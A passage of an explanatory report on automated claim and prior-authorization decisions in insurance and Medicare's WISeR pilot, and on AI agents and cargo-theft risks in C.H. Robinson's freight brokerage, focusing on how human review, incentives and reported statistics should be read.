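Even a published count would leave out the fakes that nobody caught, which would be recorded as valid claims. If an insurer's count doubled in a year, fraud might have risen or the insurer might have become better at detecting it. Insurers could estimate the rate of fakes more reliably by taking a random sample of paid claims and asking the vet or shop to confirm each document. If they checked 300 claims and found no fakes, the rule of three would put the rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence.

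When fake evidence is rare, most of the claims that detection software flags can come from honest customers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of 100,000 claims contain fake evidence, and that a detector catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 2% of the genuine claims. It flags 900 fakes and 1,980 genuine claims, so more than two-thirds of the flagged claims are genuine, and it misses 100 fakes. If only 0.1% of claims are fake, the same detector flags 90 fakes and almost 2,000 genuine claims.

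If an insurer automatically refused every flagged claim, most of the people it refused would be honest. It could instead send flagged claims to investigators, as Lemonade said in 2021 that it does with facial recognition matches. But at fifteen minutes each, the 2,880 flagged claims in the first example would take 720 hours to review, and investigators who find nothing wrong with most of them may start approving the rest without checking them carefully.

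Insurers can check claims better with evidence that the claimant doesn't control. Nemo compares food claims with weather records, and a pet insurer can ask the clinic whether it treated the animal. Travelers has an advantage with damaged cars because an appraiser or a garage can inspect them before it pays most of the money. An insurer can't inspect a stolen parka, and it couldn't pay the claim in three seconds if it had to call the shop first.

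## Health insurance refusals and the rule that a clinician must decide

Lemonade promised its customers that AI would never refuse a claim on its own. Many US health insurers must follow a similar rule, set by law or contract. Their software may approve a treatment by itself, but a clinician must make or confirm a refusal. The decisions most likely to harm a patient therefore need human approval before they take effect.

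The rule's effectiveness depends on how well the clinician reviews each case. Two older systems, at the insurers Cigna and UnitedHealth, led to lawsuits over whether clinicians had made the decisions attributed to them. AI agents that review treatment requests raise the same problem, although the two older systems were not agents because they did not plan steps or use tools.

### Cigna's PxDx

Cigna built PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", more than a decade ago to check bills for certain tests and procedures that patients had already received. The software compared the diagnosis on each bill with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considered the procedure necessary. If the diagnosis was on the list, Cigna paid automatically. Otherwise the claim went to a company doctor, who signed a refusal.

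In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors signed these refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That amounts to about 100 hours in total, compared with 25,000 hours if they had spent five minutes on each claim.

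Cigna replied that PxDx was simple sorting software without any AI, that it helped doctors get paid faster, and that it didn't deny anyone care because the review came after treatment. The last point is fair, though a patient could still be left with the bill. Whether PxDx counts as AI makes little difference to the oversight problem. Even a medically sound list can't allow for a patient with an unusual reason for a test, and a doctor can't find out about that reason without opening the file.

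Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge let part of the case go ahead and did not accept Cigna's argument that PxDx satisfied plans under which a medical director decides what care is necessary. No court appears to have ruled on how many of the refusals were wrong.

### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

UnitedHealth's nH Predict software compared a patient with earlier ones to estimate how long the patient would need care after leaving hospital, for instance in a nursing home. The company used it in its Medicare Advantage plans. The US government pays private insurers to run these plans as an alternative to traditional Medicare, the government's own insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities.

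The news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the software's prediction, or about five hours on a 20-day stay. If the report is right, staff could in theory depart from the prediction but had a strong reason not to.

Families of two patients sued UnitedHealth that November. Payerchin reported in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients' health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* that the case could involve thousands of people in 21 states. The plaintiffs alleged that UnitedHealth knew nH Predict had a 90% error rate but let its predictions override patients' own doctors. UnitedHealth replied that the tool helps staff and families plan care but doesn't make coverage decisions, and that the company's doctors apply Medicare's criteria.

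In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims, largely because federal Medicare law overrides state law. The judge let the contract claims continue because UnitedHealth's policy documents had told customers that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The company has since had to hand over internal information, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). The allegations were still unproven when Potter was writing in late September.

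### Reversal rates and error rates

The 90% in the complaint is the share of *appealed* refusals that UnitedHealth or a judge reversed. The plaintiffs also alleged that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Out of 10,000 refusals, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals. If those reversals were correct, the error rate for all refusals could be anywhere from about 0.2% to almost 100%, because nobody appealed the other 9,980.

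People who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, so the reversal rate would overstate the share of all refusals that would be reversed on appeal. But some patients with excellent cases are too ill to appeal. A reversal also doesn't always mean that the first reviewer made a mistake, because the doctor may have supplied a missing document after the refusal.

Politicians make this error too. In a June 2026 letter, the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026) and other lawmakers wrote that 75% of denied requests in Medicare Advantage "were overturned on appeal", and cited 95% for care after a hospital stay. The 75% comes from a 2018 report by the health department's inspector general and covers only the roughly 1% of refusals that somebody appealed, but a reader would take it to mean three-quarters of all refusals.

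A random sample of refusals gives a much better estimate. For a 2022 report, the inspector general had experts re-examine 250 prior authorization refusals by large Medicare Advantage insurers, and found that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That is a bad error rate for decisions about medical treatment, but far below 75% or 90%.

### How WISeR handles a request

Traditional Medicare rarely required doctors to ask permission before providing treatment. That changed for some treatments in January 2026, when CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, started a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. A private company in each state uses AI to help review requests for services such as steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators.

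CMS has good reasons to want fewer of these procedures. Its *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) cites an estimate that traditional Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022, and unnecessary surgery can injure people. When CMS earlier introduced prior authorization for routine ambulance trips, evaluators found no increase in hospital stays or deaths, but that program didn't pay reviewers a share of the savings.

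A doctor can send a request to the company directly or through the regional contractor that processes Medicare's claims. According to CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), the company first checks that the patient, doctor and service fall within the pilot. If they don't, or if essential information is missing, it dismisses the request without considering medical need. Otherwise, its software and clinicians compare the patient's records with Medicare's coverage rules. The company should normally answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient. An approval lasts 120 days.

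After a refusal, the doctor may resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician who has relevant expertise. A doctor can also skip the request, treat the patient and send the bill. The contractor then withholds payment while the company examines the records.

Nobody can formally appeal a refused request. Medicare's appeals process starts only when the contractor denies a claim, so a provider must first give the treatment and risk not being paid. The doctor must warn the patient beforehand that Medicare may not cover it. Few patients are likely to risk having to pay for an implanted nerve stimulator, so appeals will be even less useful for judging the quality of refusals than they are in Medicare Advantage.

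### What the clinician has to do

WISeR's clinician rule applies only to refusals. Software may approve requests on its own, and CMS says in its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* that it aims for "auto-approvals" wherever possible.

CMS describes the clinician's part in refusals in two ways. In its FAQ, it promises that "an appropriately licensed human clinician, not a machine" will make any recommendation to refuse. Its guide for companies requires the clinician to conduct a medical review and "confirm" that the request fails Medicare's criteria. Recommending a refusal means starting from the patient's records, but a clinician asked to confirm one may start from the software's conclusion and look for reasons to disagree. Automation bias, covered in a later section, makes the second arrangement riskier.

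The guide doesn't set a minimum review time or require companies to hide the software's conclusion until the clinician has formed an opinion. A company could therefore follow the procedure whether its reviews are careful or quick.

### Payment for refusals

The companies earn nothing for approving a request. For each refusal that stands, CMS calculates the payment as follows:

payment = typical Medicare spending × (1 − earlier refusal rate) × 25% × quality multiplier

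The typical spending is a regional average for the service. The earlier refusal rate is the share of such claims that Medicare refused on medical grounds in 2025, which CMS deducts because the company didn't cause those savings. The quality multiplier ranges from 90% to 100% and depends on measures such as accuracy and speed.

Suppose that an injection typically costs Medicare $1,000 and that Medicare used to refuse 4% of the claims (both numbers are invented). The company then earns $240 per refusal if its quality score is high, and $216 if it has the lowest possible score. It makes $240,000 from 1,000 refusals with a high score, but $259,200 from 1,200 refusals with the lowest score. The quality score alone therefore doesn't make excessive refusals unprofitable.

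CMS has stronger safeguards. Its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* provides for regular audits, and the agency can withhold payments or remove a company from the pilot. A company also loses its payment for a refusal if the doctor wins approval on a resubmission within 120 days or later wins an appeal. It receives at most one payment per patient for a given service, however many times it reviews the request, and must cover the cost of every review itself.

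These rules work well when the doctor persists. If the doctor gives up, the company keeps its $240 even if the refusal was wrong, so its most profitable mistakes are the ones nobody challenges. Software could in principle use past resubmissions to identify which clinics tend to give up, although there is no evidence that any of the companies has tried this.

Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each procedure, so defenders of the scheme can argue that doctors have the opposite incentive. That is a good reason to review requests, but a weaker reason to pay reviewers for each refusal. CMS could instead pay a flat fee per review. According to Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, the regional contractors are already reimbursed for the cost of their reviews.

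Since July, companies have been able to exempt a doctor from review if the doctor has submitted at least ten requests and had at least 90% of them approved. The company can't earn anything by refusing an exempt doctor's requests, but it saves the cost of reviewing many requests that it would have been paid nothing to approve.

### WISeR's first months

Much of what is known about the pilot comes from a lawsuit. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS for records in March and released about 1,000 pages in September. EFF's *Complaint* (2026) argued that the public couldn't tell whether the pilot had meaningful protection against wrongful refusals.

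According to the records, two of the six companies refused more than 20,000 requests between them in the first three months. One of the two, Virtix Health in Washington state, refused more requests than it approved. This alone doesn't prove that Virtix was wrong, since CMS chose services it suspected doctors were overusing. But in March CMS told Virtix that some of its decision letters were blank or had parts missing, and that its pattern of refusals raised doubts about whether it was following the rules. CMS later required a corrective action plan.

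Reviewing 20,000 refusals at ten minutes each would take about 3,300 hours, or roughly seven clinicians working full-time for the quarter. At the speed reported for PxDx, one doctor could sign them all in less than seven hours. CMS could find out which is closer to actual practice by asking the companies how long each clinician had each file open.

In Texas, the initial approval rate was 62%, rising to 84% after human review, according to a *Washington Post* analysis summarised by the American Academy of Sleep Medicine. If the 62% were automatic approvals, clinicians approved 22 of every 38 requests that the software hadn't, or 58%, which is inconsistent with signing refusals in batches. If the increase came from resubmissions, more than half of the initial refusals were later reversed, perhaps because the reviewers were wrong or because doctors had left out documents. The published figures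 fit both explanations.

EFF compares the 84% with an approval rate of 92% in Medicare Advantage. The comparison is not very informative because the 92% covers all kinds of requests, while WISeR covers only services with a reputation for waste.

#### Delays

The evidence of delay is stronger. Hanson reports on letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. On 6 February, Genzeon in New Jersey had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some of them 23 days old. By late February, CMS had learned that Zyter in Arizona hadn't sent any decision letters. One request in EFF's records went unanswered for 83 days.

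Genzeon took full responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed technical problems and a compressed start, as it had joined about a month after the others. It said its clinical reviews weren't affected. Both explanations are plausible for a programme that began six months after its announcement.

Innovaccer, the company assigned to Ohio, had warned CMS about a month before the launch that its software would be incomplete and not fully tested. CMS didn't postpone the start, so Innovaccer said it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready. Patients had little reason to object, but until then the review could add paperwork and delay without stopping any unnecessary treatment. Doctors still complained in March of waiting weeks for answers, and several described patients in severe pain.

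The Office of Sen. Cantwell published figures from the University of Washington's medical system showing that approval times had risen to 15–20 days, from one day for urgent requests and three days for standard ones. In a survey of 16 hospitals in the state, procedures that used to take about two weeks needed four to eight weeks for approval alone. These sources aren't neutral, since hospitals dislike extra paperwork and Cantwell opposes the pilot. It's also unclear what the earlier "approval times" measured, because traditional Medicare seldom required approval. KFF Health News' *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* cites a simpler figure from the same report, that nearly 100 patients in the university's system were waiting for epidural injections because of the pilot.

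#### Fewer treatments

The best evidence on the pilot's overall effect is a study of electronic health records by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett. They compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country before the pilot and during its first six months. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) reports that patients in the pilot states received 15% fewer epidural steroid injections than expected, and that use of the other targeted services was nearly 20% lower.

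WISeR probably caused most of this drop. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) points out that use of services outside the pilot didn't change significantly, so a general decline in medical care can't explain it. Levin-Scherz also notes that the records include patients who aren't on Medicare. If those patients' treatment didn't change, the drop among Medicare patients was larger than 15–20%.

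The gap narrowed between April and June. Some of the early drop may have been treatment delayed by a backlog, and doctors may also have learned how to write successful requests. Neprash said the study can't yet show whether the missing care was "wasteful or necessary". The study also can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of having to request approval at all, since a paper form might have discouraged just as many injections. CMS could test this by randomly assigning some clinics' requests to reviewers without AI.

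#### Missing figures on appeals

No figures appear to have been published on how many WISeR refusals doctors appealed, or how many of those appeals succeeded. Democrats in Congress asked CMS for more data in June (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*). Even a complete count of appeals would have the flaw described above. It would be far more useful to have doctors check a random sample of refusals without knowing what the software or the first clinician concluded. CMS audits the companies' decisions, so it may already have something close to this.

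The pilot's future is uncertain. In May the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that CMS should have submitted WISeR to Congress before it took effect. It also concluded that the launch document "effectively transfers decision-making authority" for certain claims to the companies. In July the Senate declined, by 46 votes to 50, to take up a repeal. A stopgap spending law that has left the pilot running expires on 11 December 2026, and opponents may try to end the pilot in the next spending bill. CMS has considered expanding it. A June 2025 planning document lists cancer treatment and air ambulances as possible additions, and a 20-day delay would be much more dangerous for those than for most back injections.

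### State laws and batch signing

Reports of blanket refusals made with the help of AI have become more common, according to *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence* (Raza, Gerke and Silcox, 2026). Several states have passed laws in response. A good test of these laws is whether they would have stopped a doctor using PxDx from signing fifty refusals at once without opening a file.

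California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may make that decision, and they must do so by "reviewing and considering the requesting provider's recommendation", the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. A doctor who signs decisions in batches without opening the files would therefore break the law.

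For about two decades before SB 1120, California had already allowed only competent clinicians to make these refusals, but the plaintiffs in the Cigna case allege that batch signing happened there anyway. SB 1120 also describes what the clinician must consider, which gives regulators something more definite to enforce. It doesn't say how long the review must take, so a doctor could open each file for five seconds and claim to have considered it. An insurer might also argue that a mismatch between a diagnosis and a procedure is a billing problem and doesn't involve medical necessity.

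Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, is the most direct of these laws. An insurer's medical director must "individually review" each refusal on grounds of medical necessity, exercise "independent medical judgment" and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Signing refusals in batches clearly violates the first requirement. The third applies to doctors who open every file but always agree with the software, and a violation of it is much harder to prove.

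Texas restricts the software instead. Under SB 815, in force since September 2025, reviewers may not use an automated system to make a refusal "wholly or partly". PxDx chose which claims doctors would refuse, so it probably made those decisions at least partly. But "partly" could also cover software that flags a request for a doctor who then reads it carefully. If Texas enforces the word strictly, insurers may have to stop using software to sort difficult requests, but if it doesn't, the law may permit something close to PxDx.

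Nebraska's LB 77, in force since January 2026, is weaker because it prohibits AI only as the "sole basis" for a refusal. Under that wording, Cigna could have argued that its doctors' signatures were a second basis.

So the California and Arizona laws forbid batch signing fairly clearly, Texas's probably does, and Nebraska's may not. None of them would make batch signing easy to detect. Reporters learned about the 1.2 seconds from Cigna's internal records. Regulators could routinely demand the same information and ask how often clinicians overrule the software. Some doctors would respond by leaving files open while they did something else, but signing 60,000 refusals a month unnoticed would at least be difficult.

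The laws also leave out many patients. States generally can't regulate coverage decisions in Medicare Advantage, or in the plans that large employers fund themselves, because federal law takes precedence. None of these four laws would have applied to nH Predict. WISeR operates in Arizona and Texas, but it is a federal programme and follows CMS's rules. CMS has required Medicare Advantage insurers since 2024 to consider each patient's circumstances, and has told them that a predicted length of stay isn't enough by itself to end someone's care.

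### Software that writes the appeals

Hospitals and patients have begun to automate their side of the dispute. Waystar, which sells billing software to hospitals, offers a tool that drafts appeal letters for denied claims. Claimable, a start-up, writes them for patients. Language models are well suited to this work because a good appeal mostly matches facts in the patient's records to the insurer's published criteria. A person usually still checks and sends the letter, which makes much of this software a drafting tool and not yet an agent.

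If AI makes an appeal nearly free, far more people might contest a refusal, and insurers would no longer benefit from patients giving up. That would be a significant improvement, but there is little good evidence so far that it is happening.

Claimable has reported that about 80% of its appeals succeed. Medicare Advantage insurers reversed about 82% of the prior authorization refusals that people appealed in 2023, presumably mostly without AI-written letters. A high success rate therefore isn't evidence that AI wrote better letters, although the comparison doesn't show that the software is useless, because the two groups have different insurance and different illnesses. To test whether the software helps, a hospital could randomly assign refusals to staff with and without it, and compare how many patients get treatment.

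Some hospitals use AI to catch problems in claims before submitting them. Preventing a refusal is better for the patient than winning an appeal two months later. The American Hospital Association has described a health network in Fresno, California, where prior authorization refusals by commercial insurers fell by 22% after it began checking claims this way. There was no comparison group, however, and insurers may have changed their own practices over the same period.

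No study seems to have followed the same requests through both automated review and automated appeal, so whether the two sides' automation will cancel out is mostly guesswork. WISeR's rules suggest that the effects wouldn't simply cancel. Suppose each clinician review costs the company $30. A clinic whose software resubmitted a request nine times could make a refusal worth $240 to the company unprofitable, whether or not the patient needed the treatment. Clinics without the software would still give up after the first refusal, and the company would have more reason to refuse them.

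The extra resubmissions would also go to the clinicians who must review every refusal. A company could hire more clinicians, but giving each file less time would be cheaper. More automated appeals could therefore bring back the batch signing that the clinician rule is meant to prevent.

So far, WISeR's automation appears to have created more work for hospital staff. Hospitals in Washington state told surveyors that they had added staff to handle the paperwork. Barnett raised the possibility of "relatively little change in who gets care" once doctors adapt. In that case, the program and providers would both be spending money on disputes that have little effect on patients.

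The letters may also be wrong. A model that drafts an appeal might write that a patient tried six weeks of physiotherapy when the records mention only a referral. If the insurer's criteria require six weeks, its software may approve the request automatically based on the letter. No clinician would see it, because the rule covers only refusals.

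## C.H. Robinson and Walmart: agents in freight and purchasing

Agents in freight and purchasing make new deals, whereas insurers' agents mostly decide whether to pay existing bills. They might, for example, quote a price to a customer, hire a truck or agree a discount with a supplier. C.H. Robinson, the largest US freight broker, uses agents at nearly every step of a shipment and has staff handle the exceptions. At Walmart, people set the limits of a deal in advance, and software from Pactum then negotiates with small suppliers and closes the deal.

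### What a freight broker does

A freight broker finds trucks for companies with goods to move, called shippers. The Supreme Court's *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC* (2026), discussed below, puts the number of US brokers at about 28,000. They arrange roughly a third of the country's freight and earn the difference between what the shipper pays and what the carrier (the trucking company) charges. If a shipper pays $2,000 to send a load from Chicago to Dallas and the broker hires a carrier for $1,700, the broker keeps $300. If truck prices rise before the broker hires a carrier and the cheapest one charges $2,200, the broker loses $200.

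C.H. Robinson managed about 37 million shipments for 75,000 customers in 2025, according to its annual report. It owns very little transport equipment and doesn't employ the drivers. Carriers usually contract with C.H. Robinson rather than the shipper, so an agent that hires a truck is spending C.H. Robinson's money.

After paying for transport, C.H. Robinson kept $2.59 billion of its transport revenue, or about $70 a shipment. At that margin, it matters whether an employee spends twenty minutes on a price quote.

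### From an email to an invoice

When a shipper emails C.H. Robinson to ask the price of moving, for example, twelve pallets from Chicago to Dallas, an AI agent reads the email, gets a price from the company's pricing software and emails it back. *LeanAI*, a set of company slides, gives a response time of 32 seconds. The account team sets the pricing strategy beforehand and gives feedback afterwards. The slides label this feedback "human in the loop", although nobody approves the price before the customer sees it.

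Chief executive Dave Bozeman says staff used to take up to 20 minutes per quote and answered only 60% of requests, whereas the agent answers all of them (Herrera, 2026, *Tech leaders argue AI's real future Is task augmentation, not mass layoffs*).

A quote is the first point where a misreading can cost money. If the agent reads twelve pallets as two, the price will be far too low and the shipper will probably accept it. If it reads two as twelve, the shipper will go elsewhere, and C.H. Robinson will lose the business without having a bad load to investigate. So even if the agent makes both errors equally often, most of those that turn into orders will lose money.

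When the shipper emails an order, another agent interprets and enters it in about 90 seconds. FreightWaves' *C.H. Robinson deploys a suite of AI agents into Navisphere* explains that this agent also decides whether the goods need a whole truck or can share one. For shared trucks, a separate agent assigns the freight class, a code that affects the price. Entering the order is the clearest commitment to the customer, because C.H. Robinson takes responsibility for the shipment from origin to destination when it accepts an order. Staff configure the order software but don't appear to confirm each order.

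Next, software chooses and requests pickup and delivery times, which takes about a minute. It does this before looking for a truck because carriers prefer loads with convenient times. Staff maintain a separate model for each location. In McKinsey's *The Exchange*, an interview recorded in January 2026, Bozeman said 43,000 locations had automated appointments.

C.H. Robinson then has to find a truck for the load. One agent posts available trucks, and load-matching software picks the carrier that fits best and sends it an offer. Carriers can also book loads instantly. Once a carrier accepts, C.H. Robinson owes it money. Of these decisions, the choice of carrier has the most at stake for other people on the road, and the human role in it is the least clear. C.H. Robinson writes in its annual report that "we" select the best carrier by service score, equipment, price and "other relevant factors",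 and "we" could mean an employee, a program or both.

While the truck is moving, agents collect updates and software predicts when it will arrive. FreightWaves repeats a figure of 98.2% accuracy for these predictions, but the figure means little unless we know how late a truck can be before a prediction counts as wrong. After delivery, agents handle the documents, invoice and settlement. Mistakes at this stage are easier to reverse because both the shipper and the carrier have a reason to check the amounts.

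Most of this work is handling exceptions under rules that staff set in advance. In Transport Topics' *How AI Is Transforming Logistics Operations* (2026), Mark Albrecht, C.H. Robinson's vice president for AI, said that earlier software stalled at 50–60% automation and that agents "routinely" exceed 90%. These figures apparently refer to individual processes. If a shipment has seven steps and each runs without a person 90% of the time, independently of the others, only about 48% of shipments complete all seven without a person (0.9⁷). Employees would still handle the other 52% at some point.

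### Missed pickups

C.H. Robinson's most detailed results are for less-than-truckload shipping (LTL), in which one truck carries freight from up to 20 shippers. A truck may arrive before the goods are ready, or get stuck in traffic and never arrive. Another truck then has to come the next day, which can delay the other shippers' freight too.

Teams of employees used to spend over half the day on this, checking carriers' websites, making phone calls, recording the answers and updating customers. If they couldn't find out what had happened, they ordered another truck, but often the goods still weren't ready or had already gone when it arrived.

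In January C.H. Robinson (2026) announced that two agents had taken over most of the work. One calls the carrier and asks whether it collected the shipment. The other decides what to do next. Together they can make 100 calls and 100 decisions at once. In the example on the company's slides, if the carrier says it picked up the freight at 12:03, that answer goes into the tracking system. If the carrier says the product wasn't ready, the answer goes to the second agent. Other answers seem to go to a person.

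C.H. Robinson says it has automated 95% of checks on missed pickups and saves more than 350 hours of manual work a day. It also reports cutting unnecessary return trips by 42% and moving freight up to a day faster.

The 95% figure is the share of checks that software carried out. It doesn't measure how often the software was right or how often it resolved a missed pickup without help.

The 350 hours are about what 44 people work in a day. C.H. Robinson also says the agents resolve "hundreds" of shipments a day. If that means 500, they save 42 minutes on each. That is long for one phone call, but believable if staff used to make several calls and check several websites. The 350-hour estimate depends on how long the company assumes the manual work would have taken.

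The 42% reduction is the most useful of the figures because it measures a change in actual truck trips. But the release doesn't give the number of trips or the period, and some of the reduction may come from the daily data on missed pickups that C.H. Robinson now sends carriers, which they use to fix problems at particular terminals. That data might have helped even if people rather than agents had collected it.

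The figure also captures only one kind of error. Suppose the carrier's clerk looks up the wrong shipment and tells the agent that the truck has collected the freight. The agent records this, nobody sends another truck, and the pallets stay on the dock. This doesn't increase the number of unnecessary trips, because the missed trip was necessary. To measure the agents' accuracy, C.H. Robinson would also have to count shipments that its system showed as moving when they weren't.

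### Thirty agents or hundreds

C.H. Robinson reported more than 30 agents in its January announcement and in its annual report, filed in February, but in March it wrote of "hundreds of connected AI agents". Growth can't explain the difference, since Herrera was still reporting "more than 30" in June.

The company probably counts its agents at two levels. In Transport Topics' *C.H. Robinson Expands AI Agents Across Shipment Life Cycle*, from April 2025, Albrecht described newer reasoning agents that coordinate simpler ones. If "missed pickups" is one agent in the first count, the second might include each agent under it that makes calls, reads documents or makes decisions, or each customer's version. C.H. Robinson doesn't seem to have explained this, and neither number shows how much the agents may do alone, such as whether they can hire trucks or only read emails.

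According to the March release, shipments that went through the order and appointment agents also reached the market up to 23% faster, with an "up to 35% increase" in on-time pickups. "Up to" means these are the best results, not the averages. The second figure is also ambiguous. If 60% of pickups were on time before, a 35% increase could mean 81% or 95%. The shipments that agents can process may also be the simpler ones, with clear emails and familiar warehouses, which would have gone better anyway. C.H. Robinson has enough freight to settle this by sending randomly chosen orders to staff instead.

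None of the figures above is an error rate. The announcements also give no count of complaints from shippers who received the wrong service or from carriers whom an agent misinformed. Those complaints would reveal mistakes that speed figures don't reflect.

The company keeps extending the system. The STAT Trade Times' *C.H. Robinson launches AI agents to reduce global freight delays* (2026) reported in October that agents had cut the time to quote international freight from days to minutes.

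#### Staffing

C.H. Robinson's average headcount fell from slightly over 14,500 in the third quarter of 2024 to just under 13,000 a year later. Trucking Dive attributes the reduction to task automation, and the company says productivity has risen 40% since the end of 2022. Part of the fall must instead be due to the sale of its European trucking business in February 2025. By the end of 2025 it had 11,855 employees.

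Bozeman says that the company has no target for headcount and that its success isn't tied to mass layoffs. He says automation is aimed at entry-level jobs that always had high turnover. A company with high turnover can shrink by not replacing people who leave, without dismissing anyone. According to the annual report, however, total turnover was 19% in 2025 and voluntary turnover was only 11%. The difference represents about 1,000 people whose departures weren't voluntary and may or may not have had to do with AI.

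The loss of entry-level jobs may eventually affect oversight. People learn which carriers are reliable, and how to recognize a strange answer on the phone, partly by making hundreds of routine calls. If agents make the calls, the company will need another way to train the people who handle exceptions.

### Criminals who pose as carriers

A thief used to have to break into a trailer. It is now often easier to get a broker to hand the freight over.

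The thief first needs the identity of a trucking company, and can get one by registering a new company, buying an old one with a clean record, or taking over a real company's email account. The thief then uses that identity to accept a load from a broker. In the simplest version, the thief's own driver collects the goods and disappears. In another, known as double brokering, the thief poses as a broker and hires an honest trucker, who unknowingly delivers the goods to a warehouse the thief has chosen. Some criminals steal the payment instead of the goods. After the trucker makes the proper delivery, they collect the broker's payment and never pay the trucker.

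CargoNet, which collects reports of cargo theft, recorded 3,625 incidents in the United States and Canada in 2024, 27% more than the year before, with an average loss of about $202,000. The count includes both ordinary theft and impersonation. Incidents are rare compared with tens of millions of shipments, but one average loss equals C.H. Robinson's margin on about 2,900 shipments. A broker that has agreed to cover damaged or lost freight normally recovers the money from the carrier, but can't if the carrier was an impostor.

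C.H. Robinson checks that each US carrier has a licence, insurance and federal authority to operate, first when it signs the contract and later through an outside service. Software does this kind of check well. But the check only establishes that the company is genuine, so a thief who has stolen a genuine company's identity will pass it. The broker also needs to know whether the person sending the email works there.

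C.H. Robinson couldn't practically exclude small or unfamiliar carriers, because carriers with fewer than 100 trucks moved about 72% of its truckload shipments in 2025. Many honest small carriers have one truck, a mobile phone and a free email address, so they look much like a fake firm invented by a thief.

Agents could make this fraud easier. An employee who has spoken to the same dispatcher for five years may notice an unfamiliar voice. An agent that books by email within seconds has no memory of past contacts unless somebody builds it in, and a trick that works on it once can work on many more loads. Quick payment also increases the risk, because C.H. Robinson offers carriers advances of up to 60% when they pick up a load. On a $1,700 load, a double broker could get $1,020 before the trucker has left Chicago.

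Thieves can also falsify tracking data. In November 2024 they stole two truckloads of Santo tequila and supplied false location data that made the loads appear to be on the way to Pennsylvania. An agent that only asks for a truck's position and records the answer would not have detected the theft.

Agents also make some good defences practical. Staff rarely have time to ring every carrier back on a number taken from an older, independent record, but an agent that can make 100 calls at once could do so for every load. It could also check the truck's number plate at the dock against the booking.

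The most valuable rule is probably that the agent should stop if a carrier's phone number, email address or bank account has changed recently, and wait for a person to confirm the change through the old contact details. A broker could also require a person's approval before the agent acts on loads that thieves often target, such as alcohol, copper and electronics. As with payment limits, ordinary code can enforce both rules.

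### Liability for choosing an unsafe carrier

The other risk is that a broker hires a genuine carrier that is unsafe. Shawn Montgomery lost a leg when a truck veered off the road in Illinois and hit his tractor-trailer, which had stopped on the roadside. C.H. Robinson had hired the truck's owner, Caribe Transport II. Federal regulators had given Caribe a "conditional" safety rating after allegedly finding problems with its drivers' qualifications and hours, its maintenance and its crash rate. Montgomery sued C.H. Robinson, the broker, for hiring Caribe.

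C.H. Robinson argued that federal law barred the suit. A 1994 law stops states from regulating the prices, routes and services of carriers and brokers, but preserves states' authority over safety "with respect to motor vehicles". Lower courts disagreed on whether this exception covered a broker, which owns no vehicles. On 14 May 2026 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that it does, because a duty to take care in choosing a carrier concerns the trucks that will carry the goods. Montgomery's claim could therefore proceed.

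The ruling didn't find that C.H. Robinson had been careless, and the case went back to the lower court. Justice Kavanaugh, joined by Justice Alito, added that brokers should be able to defend themselves if they act reasonably and use reputable carriers. He also noted that federal rules require brokers to pick a registered carrier but set no real safety standard for that choice.

A Texas jury soon showed how large the sums involved could be. Lockridge (2026), in *$604 Million Verdict Tests Broker Liability After Supreme Court Ruling*, describes the case, which arose from a 2021 crash in Mississippi. A truck belonging to the carrier Lupus Superior ran into stopped traffic, and three people died in the burning vehicles it struck. In July 2026 the jury found the driver, the carrier and C.H. Robinson negligent, and gave the broker the largest share of responsibility. The verdict was at first advisory,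 but Law360's *Transpo Tracker* reports that the judge has since confirmed it. C.H. Robinson has said it will appeal.

C.H. Robinson launched its first generative AI agents in 2023, after Montgomery's 2019 suit and the 2021 Texas crash, so today's agents chose neither carrier. The two cases are still a good test of what automated selection could and couldn't prevent.

A simple rule that rejects carriers with a conditional rating would have excluded Caribe but approved Lupus Superior. According to Claims Journal's *Landmark Supreme Court Ruling Is Upending How America Moves Its Goods* (2026), C.H. Robinson says that Lupus had the highest federal safety rating, kept it after a review of the crash, and had safely completed almost 270 loads. The plaintiffs' lawyers say regulators had flagged the company for unsafe driving. If so, a system that looked beyond the overall rating might have caught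 the problem, but rejecting every carrier with any flag would soon leave the broker short of trucks.

The lawyers also allege that the driver had told the carrier and C.H. Robinson that he was too sick to continue. No check at booking could have caught that. Agents now handle many of the calls and messages in which a driver might mention being ill. An agent told to find out when the truck will arrive might record "running late, driver unwell" and update the schedule. A broker could reasonably treat any mention of illness, exhaustion or faulty brakes as a reason to bring in a person immediately, much as a health service would treat chest pain.

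#### Records and thresholds

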